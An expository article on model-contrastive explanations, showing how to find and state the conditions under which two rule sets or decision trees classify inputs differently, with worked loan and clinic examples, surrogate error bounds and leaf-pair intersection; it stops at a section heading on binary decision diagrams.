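# Explaining how two rule sets or decision trees differ: conditions that one model satisfies and the other does not

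## What it means to state the difference between two models

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a class, such as "approve" or "decline" for a loan application. Developers usually build more than one for a given task, because they retrain a deployed classifier as new data come in or train several candidates and pick one. Someone then has to know which cases two of these models decide differently. A model-contrastive explanation describes the conditions under which one model accepts an input and the other rejects it, and specifies which model accepts it. *Model-contrastive explanations through symbolic reasoning* (Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term along with MERLIN, a tool that produces such explanations.

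*What Changed?* (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) describes two practical situations that raise the question of how models differ. In the first, a business periodically retrains its model, checks that accuracy has held, and redeploys it, although the new version may treat some segment of customers quite differently. In the second, an automated machine-learning system generates many candidate models, and the top few score about the same. Statistical tests can detect that a model has changed. The paper aims to go further and describe what has changed in a form that a developer or user can read.

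### An update that raises accuracy and adds errors

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that later work reuses. A doctor decides whom to enrol in a costly support programme by relying on a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a discharged patient will be readmitted. After a year she has learned that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then deploys a new classifier that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this, so she may go on trusting the system's advice on elderly patients even though it has got worse.

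Nair and colleagues cite this as a real-world example, but Bansal and colleagues constructed it as an illustration, motivated by real work on readmissions. The arithmetic still holds. Out of 1,000 patients, the old classifier misclassifies 50 and the new one 20. If all 20 were among the original 50, the update only corrects mistakes. If none were, it corrects all 50 and makes 20 new mistakes, possibly all on elderly patients. The two accuracy figures are consistent with both cases, so the number of changed predictions could be anywhere from 30 to 70.

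Bansal and colleagues tested whether an update of the second sort does harm, using paid online workers. Each worker judged 150 objects in a game, with advice from an AI partner that was right 80% of the time, and could either accept the advice or take the time to work out the answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice lost 16, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. Only workers who learned where the partner failed could make money. The partner failed under a simple condition, for instance when the object was blue and square. Halfway through, its accuracy rose to 85%. Teams did better when the remaining failures were among the old ones (for instance, only when the blue square was also small). When the update introduced failures in new places, teams did worse than those whose partner had not improved at all, because the workers had to learn the failure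 condition again. Nobody could become an expert at the task itself, so it is hard to know how large the effect would be for a doctor. But what the workers had to relearn was a short conjunction of conditions, which somebody could have told them.

The same paper proposes a compatibility score, which is the share of the cases the old model gets right that the new model also gets right. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, for three tasks (predicting reoffending, credit risk and death in hospital) and with two learning algorithms. The second classifier performed better every time, yet the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A developer can see from a low score that the new model gets wrong many cases the old one got right, but the doctor cannot learn from it that the errors involve elderly patients. Calculating the score also requires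 known outcomes, whereas finding where two models disagree does not.

### Trees, rule sets and class formulas

Conditions are easiest to extract from models made of conditions. Each internal node of a decision tree tests one feature. A case follows the branches that match its feature values until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. A rule set is a collection of conjunctions (conditions joined by "and"), and it assigns a case to the positive class if at least one conjunction holds. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs. Nair and colleagues show a rule set for mushrooms with a single conjunction, which classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has an odour and the odour is neither almond nor anise. That rule gives the right class for 98.5% of their training data.

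Seveso (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Symbolic Reasoning for Contrastive Explanations*, uses a pair of formulas small enough to check by hand:

A = a ∧ (b ∨ c)

B = ¬b ∧ (c ∨ d)

The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (one or the other or both), and ¬ means "not". Seveso writes the first formula as (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c), which comes to the same thing, and gives the letters no meaning. Suppose they describe people applying for a loan:

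- a: the applicant is salaried
- b: the applicant is an existing customer
- c: the applicant has a guarantor
- d: the applicant has savings

Model A, the earlier one, approves salaried applicants who are existing customers or have a guarantor. Model B, its replacement, approves applicants who are not yet customers and have a guarantor or savings. Model B therefore rejects every existing customer, which the bank would presumably want to know before deploying it.

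Each of these is a class formula. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, use the term for a formula that is true of exactly the inputs a classifier assigns to a given class. An input satisfies a formula if the formula comes out true once one fills in the input's values. Take an applicant who is salaried, is not a customer, has no guarantor and has savings. In A, the letter a is true but b ∨ c is false, so the whole is false and model A declines. In B, both ¬b and c ∨ d are true, so model B approves. A classifier with more than two classes has one formula for each class, and the comparison then proceeds class by class. (Logicians also call a satisfying input a "model" of the formula, an unhappy clash with machine learning, where the model is the classifier itself.)

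The difference between two models depends on which inputs satisfy their formulas, not on how their rules are written. The formula for a class in a decision tree combines the paths that end in that class. For example, a tree for model A might test whether an applicant is salaried (a), then whether she is a customer (b), and only if she isn't, whether she has a guarantor (c). Two paths end in approval, a ∧ b and a ∧ ¬b ∧ c. The rule set for the same model contains a ∧ b and a ∧ c. It omits ¬b but approves the same applicants, because a salaried customer with a guarantor already satisfies a ∧ b. Comparing rules side by side may therefore turn up a difference that affects nobody. It may also make a large difference look small, since a ∧ b and a ∧ ¬b differ only by a negation but no applicant satisfies both.

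### The four groups

Four yes/no features allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different applicants. Two yes/no models sort them into four groups.

| Group | Formula | Applicants | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | A ∧ B | 2 | Salaried non-customers with a guarantor, with or without savings |
| Only A approves | A ∧ ¬B | 4 | Salaried existing customers, whatever else is true of them |
| Only B approves | ¬A ∧ B | 4 | Non-customers without a salary who have a guarantor, savings or both; salaried non-customers with savings and no guarantor |
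| Neither approves | ¬A ∧ ¬B | 6 | Existing customers without a salary; non-customers with neither guarantor nor savings |

The A-only region contains the inputs that satisfy A ∧ ¬B, and the B-only region contains those that satisfy ¬A ∧ B. A difference rule is a conjunction of conditions that picks out inputs on which the two models disagree. In this example, the difference rule "salaried and an existing customer" covers the whole A-only region, but the rule "not salaried, not a customer, has a guarantor" covers only two of the four applicants in the B-only region.

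Reporting only that the models disagree about eight applicants out of sixteen would hide the part people care about, because four of the eight lose a loan when the bank switches from A to B and the other four gain one. The need to separate these groups is also why both formulas include a negation. Geibinger and colleagues follow the philosopher Peter Lipton in allowing the two properties being compared to be compatible, while requiring an explanation to pick out cases where only one of them holds. For example, a salaried non-customer with a guarantor satisfies both A and B, so an account of why B approves her can explain B well without explaining how the models differ.

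The counts are of kinds of applicant, so four kinds out of sixteen need not make up a quarter of actual applicants. Salaried existing customers, who make up the A-only region, may be nine in ten applicants at one bank and almost none at a bank that opened last month. The formulas show where the models disagree, but finding out how often they disagree requires data on real applicants.

### Why equal accuracy settles so little

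Suppose that the sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, and that those approved by at least one model would repay while all others would default. Ten kinds would then repay. Model A approves six of these and wrongly declines four, and it correctly declines the six kinds that would default. It is therefore right about 12 kinds out of 16, or 75%. Model B is also 75% accurate, but it makes its mistakes on different applicants. The two models disagree about half of all applicants, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would consider them interchangeable.

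Whenever two yes/no models disagree about a case, exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate on the same cases, each is therefore right in half of their disagreements. Equal accuracy does not determine how many disagreements there are, whom they affect, or whether they lie in the A-only or the B-only region. Two models that are each right 90% of the time may agree on every case or disagree on as many as 20% of cases.

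Seveso also used data to test whether changes in a model's logic are related to changes in its performance. The thesis's tool, ContrXT, estimates for each class how much of the decision logic a retrained model has added or dropped. On about 18,000 newsgroup posts in 20 topics, the share of added logic showed no significant correlation with the change in the model's F1 score, a standard measure of how well it recognises a class (ρ = −0.14, p = 0.21). Seveso takes this to confirm that the two are unrelated, which seems a bit strong, since a test on twenty classes could easily miss a modest correlation. Still, the result is consistent with the arithmetic, which holds whatever the correlation is.

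### Which "why" question this is

Asking why a model's decision about someone changed is asking a contrastive question, and philosophers had classified such questions before machine learning researchers studied them. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, use the example of a theft, where one can ask why John stole a bike rather than something else, or why he stole something rather than nothing. Both questions are about the same event, but their answers will have little to do with each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophy and psychology for AI researchers, adopts Lipton's names for the two sides of a contrastive question. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative that did not.

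An earlier article by the same two philosophers, Weber and Van Bouwel (2002), *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 3*, speaks of P-, O- and T-contrasts between social facts. Miller gives the general forms, and they carry over to loans easily enough:

- P-contrast (between properties): why did the model decline this applicant, rather than approve her?
- O-contrast (between objects): why did it decline this applicant, while it approved that one?
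- T-contrast (between times): why did it approve this applicant in March and decline her in September?

Seveso adds an M-contrast between models, the question of why this applicant gets a yes under one model and a no under the other. The two models may come from different training data, different learning algorithms, or the same algorithm with different settings.

The T-contrast seems to suit a retrained model, and Seveso first framed the problem that way, but it also covers changes in the applicant. If a bank approved an applicant in March and declined her in September, she may have lost her job in between, and the same model could have produced both decisions. Or her circumstances may be unchanged, and the bank has replaced model A with model B. The M-contrast holds the applicant fixed and varies only the model, so any remaining difference must come from the models. That makes it the clearer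 question for someone deciding whether to release an update, and it applies equally to two candidate models that nobody has deployed yet.

Contrastive questions are worth asking because their answers can leave out so much. Weber and Van Bouwel imagine two neighbouring cities that used to have cholera outbreaks together after heavy rain. One year, only one of them has an outbreak after the rain. Rain fell on both cities, so it cannot explain the difference, which is instead explained by the sewers the healthy city had built since the last outbreak. Miller makes the same point about a program that identifies insects and spiders. An explanation of why it labels a picture "beetle" instead of "spider" need only mention the six legs, and can leave out the eyes, wings and stingers.

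Miller also complains that much work in AI answers contrastive questions with two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil. Printing models A and B side by side would do the same. The reader would have all the information she needs but would still have to find the differences herself, which is manageable for four letters but impractical for two trees with a hundred leaves each.

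Miller points out that people often ask "why?" without stating the foil, so the listener has to guess it. This difficulty doesn't arise when comparing two models, because the other model's decision is the foil. However, these explanations only partly answer "why?". They give the conditions under which A and B decide differently, but not what in the new training data or the learning algorithm caused B to decide against existing customers. Someone who wants to repair B will have to investigate that separately.

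### Local explanations, global explanations and surrogates

Seveso words the M-contrast as a question about a single object, and it can be answered for that object alone. A local explanation accounts for a model's decision on one input. The best-known contrastive kind of local explanation is the counterfactual explanation, which gives a smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. A global explanation accounts for a model's behaviour over all inputs. The doctor in the readmission example needs a global explanation, or at least one that covers more than her current patient, because she has to know in advance which patients to be careful with.

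Geibinger and colleagues distinguish two senses of "global" explanation. In the weaker sense, an explanation is a condition that would explain the decision on any input that meets it. In the stronger sense, it describes the whole classifier. The same distinction applies to difference rules. "Not salaried, not a customer, has a guarantor" is correct for every applicant it covers, but it leaves out half of the B-only region, including the salaried applicant with savings. Geibinger and colleagues aim for the stronger kind and compare everything that satisfies A ∧ ¬B with everything that satisfies ¬A ∧ B.

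Many deployed classifiers are neither trees nor rule sets, and nobody can read a class formula off a neural network or a forest of several hundred trees. The usual remedy is to train a surrogate, a readable tree or rule set that imitates the model's outputs. The training labels are the model's decisions, right or wrong, and the surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match them. Seveso treats choosing a surrogate as maximizing fidelity under a user-set limit on complexity, such as a maximum number of leaves.

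When two models are compared through surrogates, the errors of both surrogates add up. If each surrogate differs from its original on 5% of cases, the surrogates may disagree on up to 10% of all cases even though the originals agree on them. If an update changes 3% of decisions, most of the reported difference could then come from surrogate errors. When the deployed models are themselves small trees or rule sets, no surrogates are needed, and the A-only and B-only regions are exact.

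## Putting both models into the same conditions

The two loan models were easy to compare because both used the same four yes/no features. Most trained trees instead test numbers such as age or income against thresholds, and retraining usually changes those thresholds. Comparing models A and B then requires first rewriting both in terms of one shared list of conditions and working out which combinations of those conditions can occur.

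### From a tree to its class formulas

As with the loan tree, a class formula joins the paths that end in the class. Seveso's code collects these paths in a single pass down the tree, keeping a list of the conditions on the current path. At each split, it adds the condition to the list for one branch and its negation to the list for the other. It stores the list, as one conjunction, only when it reaches a leaf of the chosen class. A tree sends every input to exactly one leaf, so exactly one of its class formulas is true of any input.

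Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives the example of a tree that tests a person's age and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) and answers yes or no. Three paths lead to yes:

(age under 18 ∧ BMI at least 30) ∨ (age 18 to 39 ∧ BMI at least 27) ∨ (age 40 or over ∧ BMI at least 25)

Darwiche doesn't say what the answers mean. Suppose yes means a clinic offers the patient a diabetes test, and call this tree model A.

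### Merging the thresholds

Age and BMI can take infinitely many values, but the tree compares them with only a few thresholds. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) uses the n thresholds that a tree has for a feature to divide the number line into n + 1 intervals. Changing the feature's value within one interval never changes the tree's answer. In the paper's example, a tree that identifies species of iris tests petal width at 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7 and petal length at 4.9. This gives four intervals for width and two for length, so every flower falls into one of eight combinations, and the tree treats all flowers in the same combination alike.

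To compare two trees, one pools the thresholds of both before cutting each feature's range into intervals. An iris tree trained by Geibinger and colleagues includes tests of petal length at 2.45 and 4.75 and of petal width at 1.65. Pooling these with the thresholds above gives three thresholds for length and four for width. These create four intervals for length and five for width, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 kinds of flower. Two flowers of the same kind pass and fail the same tests, so a comparison that covers the 20 kinds covers every possible flower.

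Putting both models into the same conditions makes the list longer. Retraining tends to shift thresholds slightly, and each shift creates a narrow interval, such as widths between 1.65 and 1.7, that may contain hardly any real flowers. The problem is much worse with large models. Darwiche mentions random forests (collections of trees that vote) whose thresholds divide a single feature into thousands of intervals.

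Suppose the clinic retrains its model, and model B differs from A only in that the lowest BMI limit starts at age 45 instead of 40. The pooled list has six conditions: age at least 18, 40 and 45, and BMI at least 25, 27 and 30. These divide each feature into four intervals, which makes 16 kinds of patient. The models disagree about one kind, patients aged 40 to 44 with a BMI of at least 25 but under 27, who are offered the test by model A but not by model B.

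### Impossible combinations

Most software for comparing formulas works with yes/no variables and doesn't represent what they stand for. PyXAI, an explanation library from the French computer science laboratory CRIL, turns each threshold test in a tree into one such variable. The iris conditions "petal length at most 2.45 cm" and "petal length at most 4.75 cm" then become two separate variables. Logic alone allows the first to be true while the second is false, although no petal can be both at most 2.45 cm and longer than 4.75 cm.

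In the clinic example, six separate yes/no conditions allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which only 16 describe a possible patient. If both trees test age at 18, then age at 40 or 45, and finally BMI, a program that compares their formulas over all 64 combinations will find eight disagreements, four in the A-only region and four in the B-only region. Seven of the eight are impossible, such as patients who are at least 45 but under 40. The program would therefore wrongly report that the new model offers tests to some patients whom the old one turned away.

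Impossible combinations of conditions can even make two equivalent models look different. One tree might test length at 4.75 and then at 2.45, giving the formula "at most 4.75 and at most 2.45", while another tests only at 2.45. Both formulas select the same flowers, but their values differ when "at most 2.45" is true and "at most 4.75" is false, a combination that no length can satisfy.

The remedy is to add a constraint, Ψ, that is true of exactly the possible combinations. For thresholds, Ψ only needs to link each condition to the next lower one: at least 45 implies at least 40, and at least 40 implies at least 18. CRIL uses a loan model with three conditions (income over $20,000, income over $30,000, and a permanent job) and links the two income conditions in this way, which leaves six possible combinations out of eight. The A-only region is then A ∧ ¬B ∧ Ψ, and the B-only region is ¬A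 ∧ B ∧ Ψ. In the clinic example, the A-only region contains one combination and the B-only region contains none.

Checking a short rule needs a little more care, as Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020) show in *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*. For example, a model might have two features, X and Y, with three possible values each, and accept an input if X = 1 or Y = 1. "X = 1" is then a correct rule for acceptance. But if one adds Ψ to the model's formula with "and", the rule fails the check, because X = 1 can occur together with a nonsensical setting of the letters for Y, which violates Ψ. Choi and colleagues instead check whether every combination that satisfies the rule is either accepted or impossible. So one adds Ψ with "and" when counting disagreements, but when checking a rule one tests only the combinations that already satisfy Ψ.

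Constraints can also shorten a rule. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) treats a classifier as a function defined only on the allowed inputs, and requires that using constraints never make an explanation longer. "BMI at least 25, under 27 and under 30" can drop "under 30". The paper also allows constraints that don't come from thresholds, such as a requirement that a buyer configuring a product choose exactly one of two basic versions. These are riskier than constraints based on the ordering of numbers, which is not in doubt, because a mistaken one would hide real disagreements.

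After comparing two models, Seveso's tool ContrXT drops any rule that no record in either dataset satisfies. This removes rules that describe only impossible inputs, but it also removes rules about possible inputs not yet recorded, such as a type of customer the bank has not had yet. A rule that covers both possible and impossible combinations can remain, so the data check cannot replace Ψ in an exact comparison.

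Keeping the conditions numeric also avoids the problem. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that stores each path of a tree as a fact about numeric variables and uses a constraint solver to determine, for example, that no length is both at most 2.45 and above 4.75. The tool also accepts trees that test weighted sums of features, for which impossible combinations would be harder to list by hand. For example, an income over 30 and savings over 15 together imply that income plus twice the savings exceeds 50, although neither condition implies it alone.

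### Quantiles, one-hot and ordinal conditions

If the models are not trees, they don't come with thresholds, so someone has to choose where to split each numeric feature into intervals. A common choice is quantiles, which put roughly the same number of records into each interval. Quartiles, for example, divide the records into quarters. There are two common ways to turn these intervals into yes/no conditions.

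One-hot encoding has one condition per interval ("in the third quarter"), and exactly one of these conditions must be true. Ordinal encoding has one condition per cut ("above the second cut"), and each condition implies the one before it. Choi and colleagues call the ordinal version a prefix encoding. The table shows what a single conjunction can express when a feature is cut into quarters.

| Statement | One-hot | Ordinal |
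|---|---|---|
| In the third quarter | In the third | Above the second cut, not above the third |
| Above the median | Not in the first, not in the second | Above the second cut |
| In the lowest or highest quarter | Not in the second, not in the third | Needs two separate rules |

Ordinal conditions suit rules with a direction, such as "BMI at least 27", and stay short no matter how many intervals there are. With ten intervals, "above the median" is still one ordinal condition but takes five one-hot negations. One-hot conditions can express any selection of intervals, including selections with gaps. Choi and colleagues prove that a single conjunction of ordinal conditions cannot express a selection with gaps. Both encodings need the constraint Ψ to rule out impossible combinations, since ten intervals give 1,024 one-hot combinations or 512 ordinal ones, of which only ten are possible.

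Seveso's office experiment shows how one-hot encoding can hide a simple difference between two models. Both models predict from light, temperature, humidity and CO₂ readings whether the room is occupied, but one learned from daytime records and the other from night-time records. With the readings one-hot encoded by quartile, the comparison produced two rules. Both models count the room as occupied when the light is in the top quarter, and only the night model does so when it is in the third quarter. Together, these rules describe one change, a lower light threshold at night, but the encoding makes them look unrelated. Seveso acknowledges that one-hot encoding can produce a rule such as "positive if age is not in the third quartile", which leaves the reader to work out what happens in the other quartiles.

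Seveso then repeated the office comparison with ordinal conditions and obtained rules that respect the order of the light levels. But this second run also replaced the tree surrogates with RuleFit, another rule-learning algorithm, so it can't show how much of the change in the rules came from the encoding.

Darwiche raises a related objection, that breaking a feature into yes/no pieces can make explanations needlessly narrow. For example, Model A offers a test to a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28. If an explanation can mention only the intervals her values fall in, it has to be "age 40 or over and BMI from 27 to under 30". An explanation that can combine neighbouring intervals can give the broader sufficient condition "age 18 or over and BMI at least 27". Difference rules would have the same problem, and might list several narrow cases where one broader condition would do.

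If a report states conditions as quantiles without printing the cut points, readers can't tell which light levels "third quarter" covers. Both models also need the same cuts, because if someone computes the quartiles separately for day and night, the phrase will refer to different light levels in the two models. Quantiles also hide any difference that falls within an interval. For example, thresholds of 4.75 and 4.9 become indistinguishable if both lie in the same quarter.

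Coarse cuts may still be good enough for prediction. *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization* (2024) reports relatively accurate classifiers that consist of short formulas over features cut into very coarse intervals. This is only weak evidence that coarse cuts also work for comparing models. If an update affects 2% of cases, merging the relevant intervals could erase the whole difference between the two models while hardly changing the accuracy of either.

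### Models that are not trees or rule sets

Some models that are not decision trees also have an exact class formula. Darwiche describes a classifier that calculates the probability of pregnancy from three medical tests and answers yes if it is at least 90%. Three yes/no tests have only eight possible combinations of results, so the formula can list the ones that lead to yes. A random forest's formula combines the formulas of its individual trees by majority vote. A neural network also has an exact formula if its inputs are yes/no values and each unit outputs 0 or 1. Researchers have compiled such networks with hundreds of inputs, including one that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1.

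The resulting formulas can be far too large for a person to read, and the method does not extend to every network. Darwiche contrasts such exact methods with those that only observe a classifier's outputs on different inputs, which scale better but offer no hard guarantees. Surrogates are in the second group. ContrXT trains a surrogate for each class of each model and compares the surrogates' formulas. Because it trains them separately, an input might satisfy the formulas for more than one class or for none. For example, a newsgroup post might match two topics.

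Seveso measures the surrogates' fidelity, or how well they imitate their models, mainly by weighted F1. The F1 score of a class combines precision (the share of cases the surrogate puts in the class that the original model also puts there) and recall (the share of cases the original model puts in the class that the surrogate also puts there). Weighted F1 averages the class scores, weighting each by the size of its class.

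| Test | What differed between the models | Fidelity (weighted F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 newsgroups | Older or newer posts | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Eight tabular datasets | The half of the dataset used for training | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| The same eight datasets | The learning algorithm | 0.65 to 1.00 |

On the newsgroup posts, the kind of model made little difference to the surrogates' fidelity. Seveso tried six algorithms, from naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) to the neural language model BERT, and BERT's surrogates had the highest fidelity. On the tabular data, fidelity varied much more across algorithms. The lowest figure, 0.65, is for boosted trees (trees trained in sequence to correct earlier errors) on a breast cancer dataset of only 286 patients.

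A support vector machine, which separates classes with a geometric boundary, did little better on data about forest cover. Its surrogates had an average fidelity of 0.66 over four classes, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Because fidelity cannot exceed 1, a spread that wide means at least one class scored below 0.4. We could learn very little about the support vector machine from a difference rule for that class. Fidelity also varied between comparisons of the same model. The boosted model for forest cover had a fidelity of 0.90 when Seveso compared it with one model, 0.89 with another and 0.78 with two more.

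Seveso concludes that fidelity is "in all cases high". That is reasonable for the tests that varied the data, but I would not call 0.65 high. The statement also hides the cases where readers most need a warning.

Seveso also tested what affects fidelity. Deeper surrogate trees were more faithful (p = 0.002), as expected, since each extra level can double the number of leaves. But every leaf of the chosen class adds a conjunction to the formula, and a tree ten levels deep can have 1,024 leaves. Greater fidelity therefore means a longer formula, and usually a longer difference to read.

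Seveso tried 2, 4 and 10 quantiles on each dataset and found that the number had no significant effect on fidelity (linear regression, p = 0.069). This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because the p-value is only just above the usual cut-off of 0.05 and Seveso gives no estimate of the size of the effect. The original models had also learned from data already cut into quantiles, so the test measures how well a surrogate copies a model given the same intervals, and cannot detect what the cutting itself removed. Seveso's advice that someone who knows the subject should choose the cuts is still sound. For age, that might mean separating children, the middle-aged and the elderly.

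### How surrogate errors distort the difference

Suppose that A's surrogate gives a different answer from A on a share e₁ of inputs, and B's surrogate differs from B on a share e₂. Let D be the share on which A and B disagree, and D′ the share on which their surrogates disagree. If the surrogates disagree about an input, then either the original models disagree about it too, or at least one surrogate is wrong there. Hence D′ is at most D + e₁ + e₂. The same argument with the originals and surrogates exchanged shows that D is at most D′ + e₁ + e₂. Together these give

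D − e₁ − e₂ ≤ D′ ≤ D + e₁ + e₂

With errors of 10% each and a true disagreement of 15%, the surrogates may disagree on anything from 0% to 35% of inputs. Yes/no models can reach both extremes. The surrogates disagree on 35% if they err on different inputs, all of which the originals agree on. They disagree on none if each is wrong about a different half of the real disagreements (7.5% of inputs) and both are wrong on the same additional 2.5%, where the originals agree. Errors that both surrogates make on the same input cancel out, and jointly trained surrogates may have more of them.

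The bound applies only to how much the surrogates disagree, not to where they disagree. With the same figures, the surrogates' errors could hide all the real disagreements and create false ones on another 5% of inputs. Every difference rule would then be wrong, even though 5% might seem a plausible change for an update.

The bound needs the share of inputs a surrogate gets wrong, and F1 doesn't measure that share, so a fidelity of 0.90 can't be entered as an error of 10%. Suppose a model accepts 10 of 100 applicants. One surrogate rejects everybody, and another accepts those 10 and 10 more. Each is wrong about 10 applicants, an error of 10%. Yet the weighted F1 is about 0.85 for the first surrogate and 0.91 for the second, so subtracting from 1 would give errors of 15% and 9%. Seveso's figures are also averages over the surrogates for several classes, so the error for one class may be much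 larger than the average.

The bound also requires both errors to be measured on the same inputs. In the tests that varied the data, Seveso measured each surrogate on its own half of the dataset. A surrogate that imitates the night model almost perfectly at night may do badly on daytime readings, which the comparison also covers. Using the bound therefore requires running both models and both surrogates on the same cases and counting how often each surrogate differs from its original. The same run also gives the true disagreement rate between A and B on those cases, because counting their disagreements requires no surrogate.

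## Computing the exact difference

Counting disagreements on a set of records shows how often two models differ, but not under which conditions. If both models are decision trees, a short procedure can find all the conditions under which they differ, across all possible inputs. Rule sets can be compared in the same way, though the work can grow exponentially with the number of rules. The calculation is just as exact for surrogates, but it gives the difference between the surrogates, including their errors in approximating the original models.

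### Intersecting the leaves of two trees

Every input ends at one leaf of tree A and one leaf of tree B, so it belongs to exactly one pair of leaves. The models disagree about it if the two leaves have different labels. This gives a procedure for finding both regions:

1. List the leaves of each tree, with the label of each leaf and the conditions on the path to it.
2. Take every pair made up of one leaf from A and one from B, and skip the pairs whose labels match.
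3. Join the conditions of the two leaves with "and". For each feature, keep only the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.
4. Discard the pair if these limits contradict each other for any feature, such as income over 80 and at most 50.
5. Assign what remains to the A-only region if A's leaf is the one that approves, and otherwise to the B-only region.

*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) defines a difference region in the same way, as a non-empty intersection of the path conditions of two leaves with different labels. Each such intersection is a difference rule. Because every input belongs to exactly one pair of leaves, the rules never overlap, and together they cover every disagreement. With three or more classes, only the last step changes, and it sorts the rules by both labels (for instance, "approve under A, refer to a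 manager under B").

The conditions stay numeric throughout, so step 4 removes impossible combinations of thresholds without a separate constraint Ψ. Constraints that don't come from thresholds still need their own check.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender records income and debt in thousands of dollars. Model A approves anyone with an income over 80, as well as anyone with an income over 40 and a debt of at most 10. Model B approves anyone with an income over 50 and a debt of at most 15.

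Written as a tree, A tests income at 80, then income at 40, then debt at 10, so it has four leaves. B tests income at 50, then debt at 15, so it has three. Of the 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of leaves, the two leaves have different labels in six.

| Leaf of A | Leaf of B | Intersection | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve: income over 80 | Decline: income at most 50 | Empty | |
| Approve: income over 80 | Decline: income over 50, debt over 15 | Income over 80, debt over 15 | A only |
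| Approve: income over 40 up to 80, debt at most 10 | Decline: income at most 50 | Income over 40 up to 50, debt at most 10 | A only |
| Approve: income over 40 up to 80, debt at most 10 | Decline: income over 50, debt over 15 | Empty | |
| Decline: income over 40 up to 80, debt over 10 | Approve: income over 50, debt at most 15 | Income over 50 up to 80, debt over 10 up to 15 | B only |
| Decline: income at most 40 | Approve: income over 50, debt at most 15 | Empty | |

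Three intersections are non-empty. If the lender replaces A with B, an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 5 loses her loan, and so does one with an income of 90 and a debt of 20. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 12 gains one. None of the three intersections appears as a rule in either tree. For instance, "income over 80, debt over 15" combines a threshold from A with one from B, so someone reading the two trees separately could easily miss it.

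### How much work this takes

If A has m leaves and B has n, there are at most m × n intersections to compute. In practice there are fewer, because pairs with matching labels drop out. In the example, A has two approving and two declining leaves, and B has one approving and two declining, which leaves 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6 of the 12 pairs to check. Two 100-leaf trees have 10,000 pairs, which a computer can go through almost instantly. There are also at most m × n difference rules, but several thousand would be far too many to read, and finding the shortest way to state them is a harder problem.

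*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) uses the same comparison to decide whether two trees are equivalent, meaning they give every input the same label. The algorithm stops at the first pair of leaves, one from each tree, that have different labels and can both be reached by the same input. It handles numeric features and any number of classes. An earlier method, by McTavish and colleagues, first rewrites each tree as a shortest possible rule set. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev constructed a family of trees that are especially hard for that method. The rewriting took 46 minutes for a tree with 39 nodes and had not finished after more than 41 hours for one with 45 nodes. Comparing leaves took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes, 57 seconds for 3,003 nodes and 469 seconds for 6,003.

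Doubling the nodes from 3,003 to 6,003 multiplied the time by about eight, so these times grow roughly with the cube of the tree size. This fits Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's bound, which is the product of the two tree sizes times the smaller of the two. The extra factor comes from comparing the conditions on every pair of paths. Most trained trees are much shallower than these, so the extra factor should matter less for them.

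*Decision Trees* (Zantema, 1998) gives an equivalence test for trees with yes/no features and two classes, which goes down both trees together. It also shows that, in the worst case, the smallest single tree for "both models approve" has more internal nodes than the product of the two original counts. The same holds for A ∧ ¬B, because swapping the labels on B's leaves gives a tree for ¬B. Keeping the difference as a list of intersections is therefore safer than drawing it as a single tree.

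### Binary decision diagrams

The leaf-pair method needs models that have leaves, but a binary decision diagram (BDD) can represent trees, rule sets and any other yes/no formula. Like a tree, a BDD is a graph of yes/no tests that ends in "true" or "false", but several branches can lead to the same test. In *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, Bryant (1986) developed the standard version to check the logic of digital circuits. In this version, every path makes its tests in the same order but can skip tests it doesn't need.

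One way to obtain a BDD is to start with a complete tree that tests every feature and then reduce it. Reduction merges all the endpoints with the same answer. It also merges any two tests of the same feature that have the same successors, and it removes a test if both of its branches lead to the same place. These steps repeat until none applies. The loan models A = a ∧ (b ∨ c) and B = ¬b ∧ (c ∨ d) have four features, so a complete tree has 15 tests. With the order a, b, c, d, reduction leaves three tests for each model:

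- **A:** If a is false, the answer is false. Otherwise test b. If b is true, the answer is true, and if not, c decides.
- **B:** If b is true, the answer is false. Otherwise test c. If c is true, the answer is true, and if not, d decides.

Bryant proves that each formula has only one reduced diagram once the variable order is fixed. Two models are therefore equivalent if and only if their diagrams are identical, and a region is empty if and only if its diagram is the single answer "false".

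A model can have more than one shortest rule set. For example, (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (c ∧ ¬a) and (¬a ∧ b) ∨ (¬b ∧ c) ∨ (¬c ∧ a) are both true exactly when a, b and c are not all the same. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev raise this as a risk for the McTavish method, which can report a difference between two equivalent trees unless the program always chooses the same shortest version.

### Combining two diagrams with Apply

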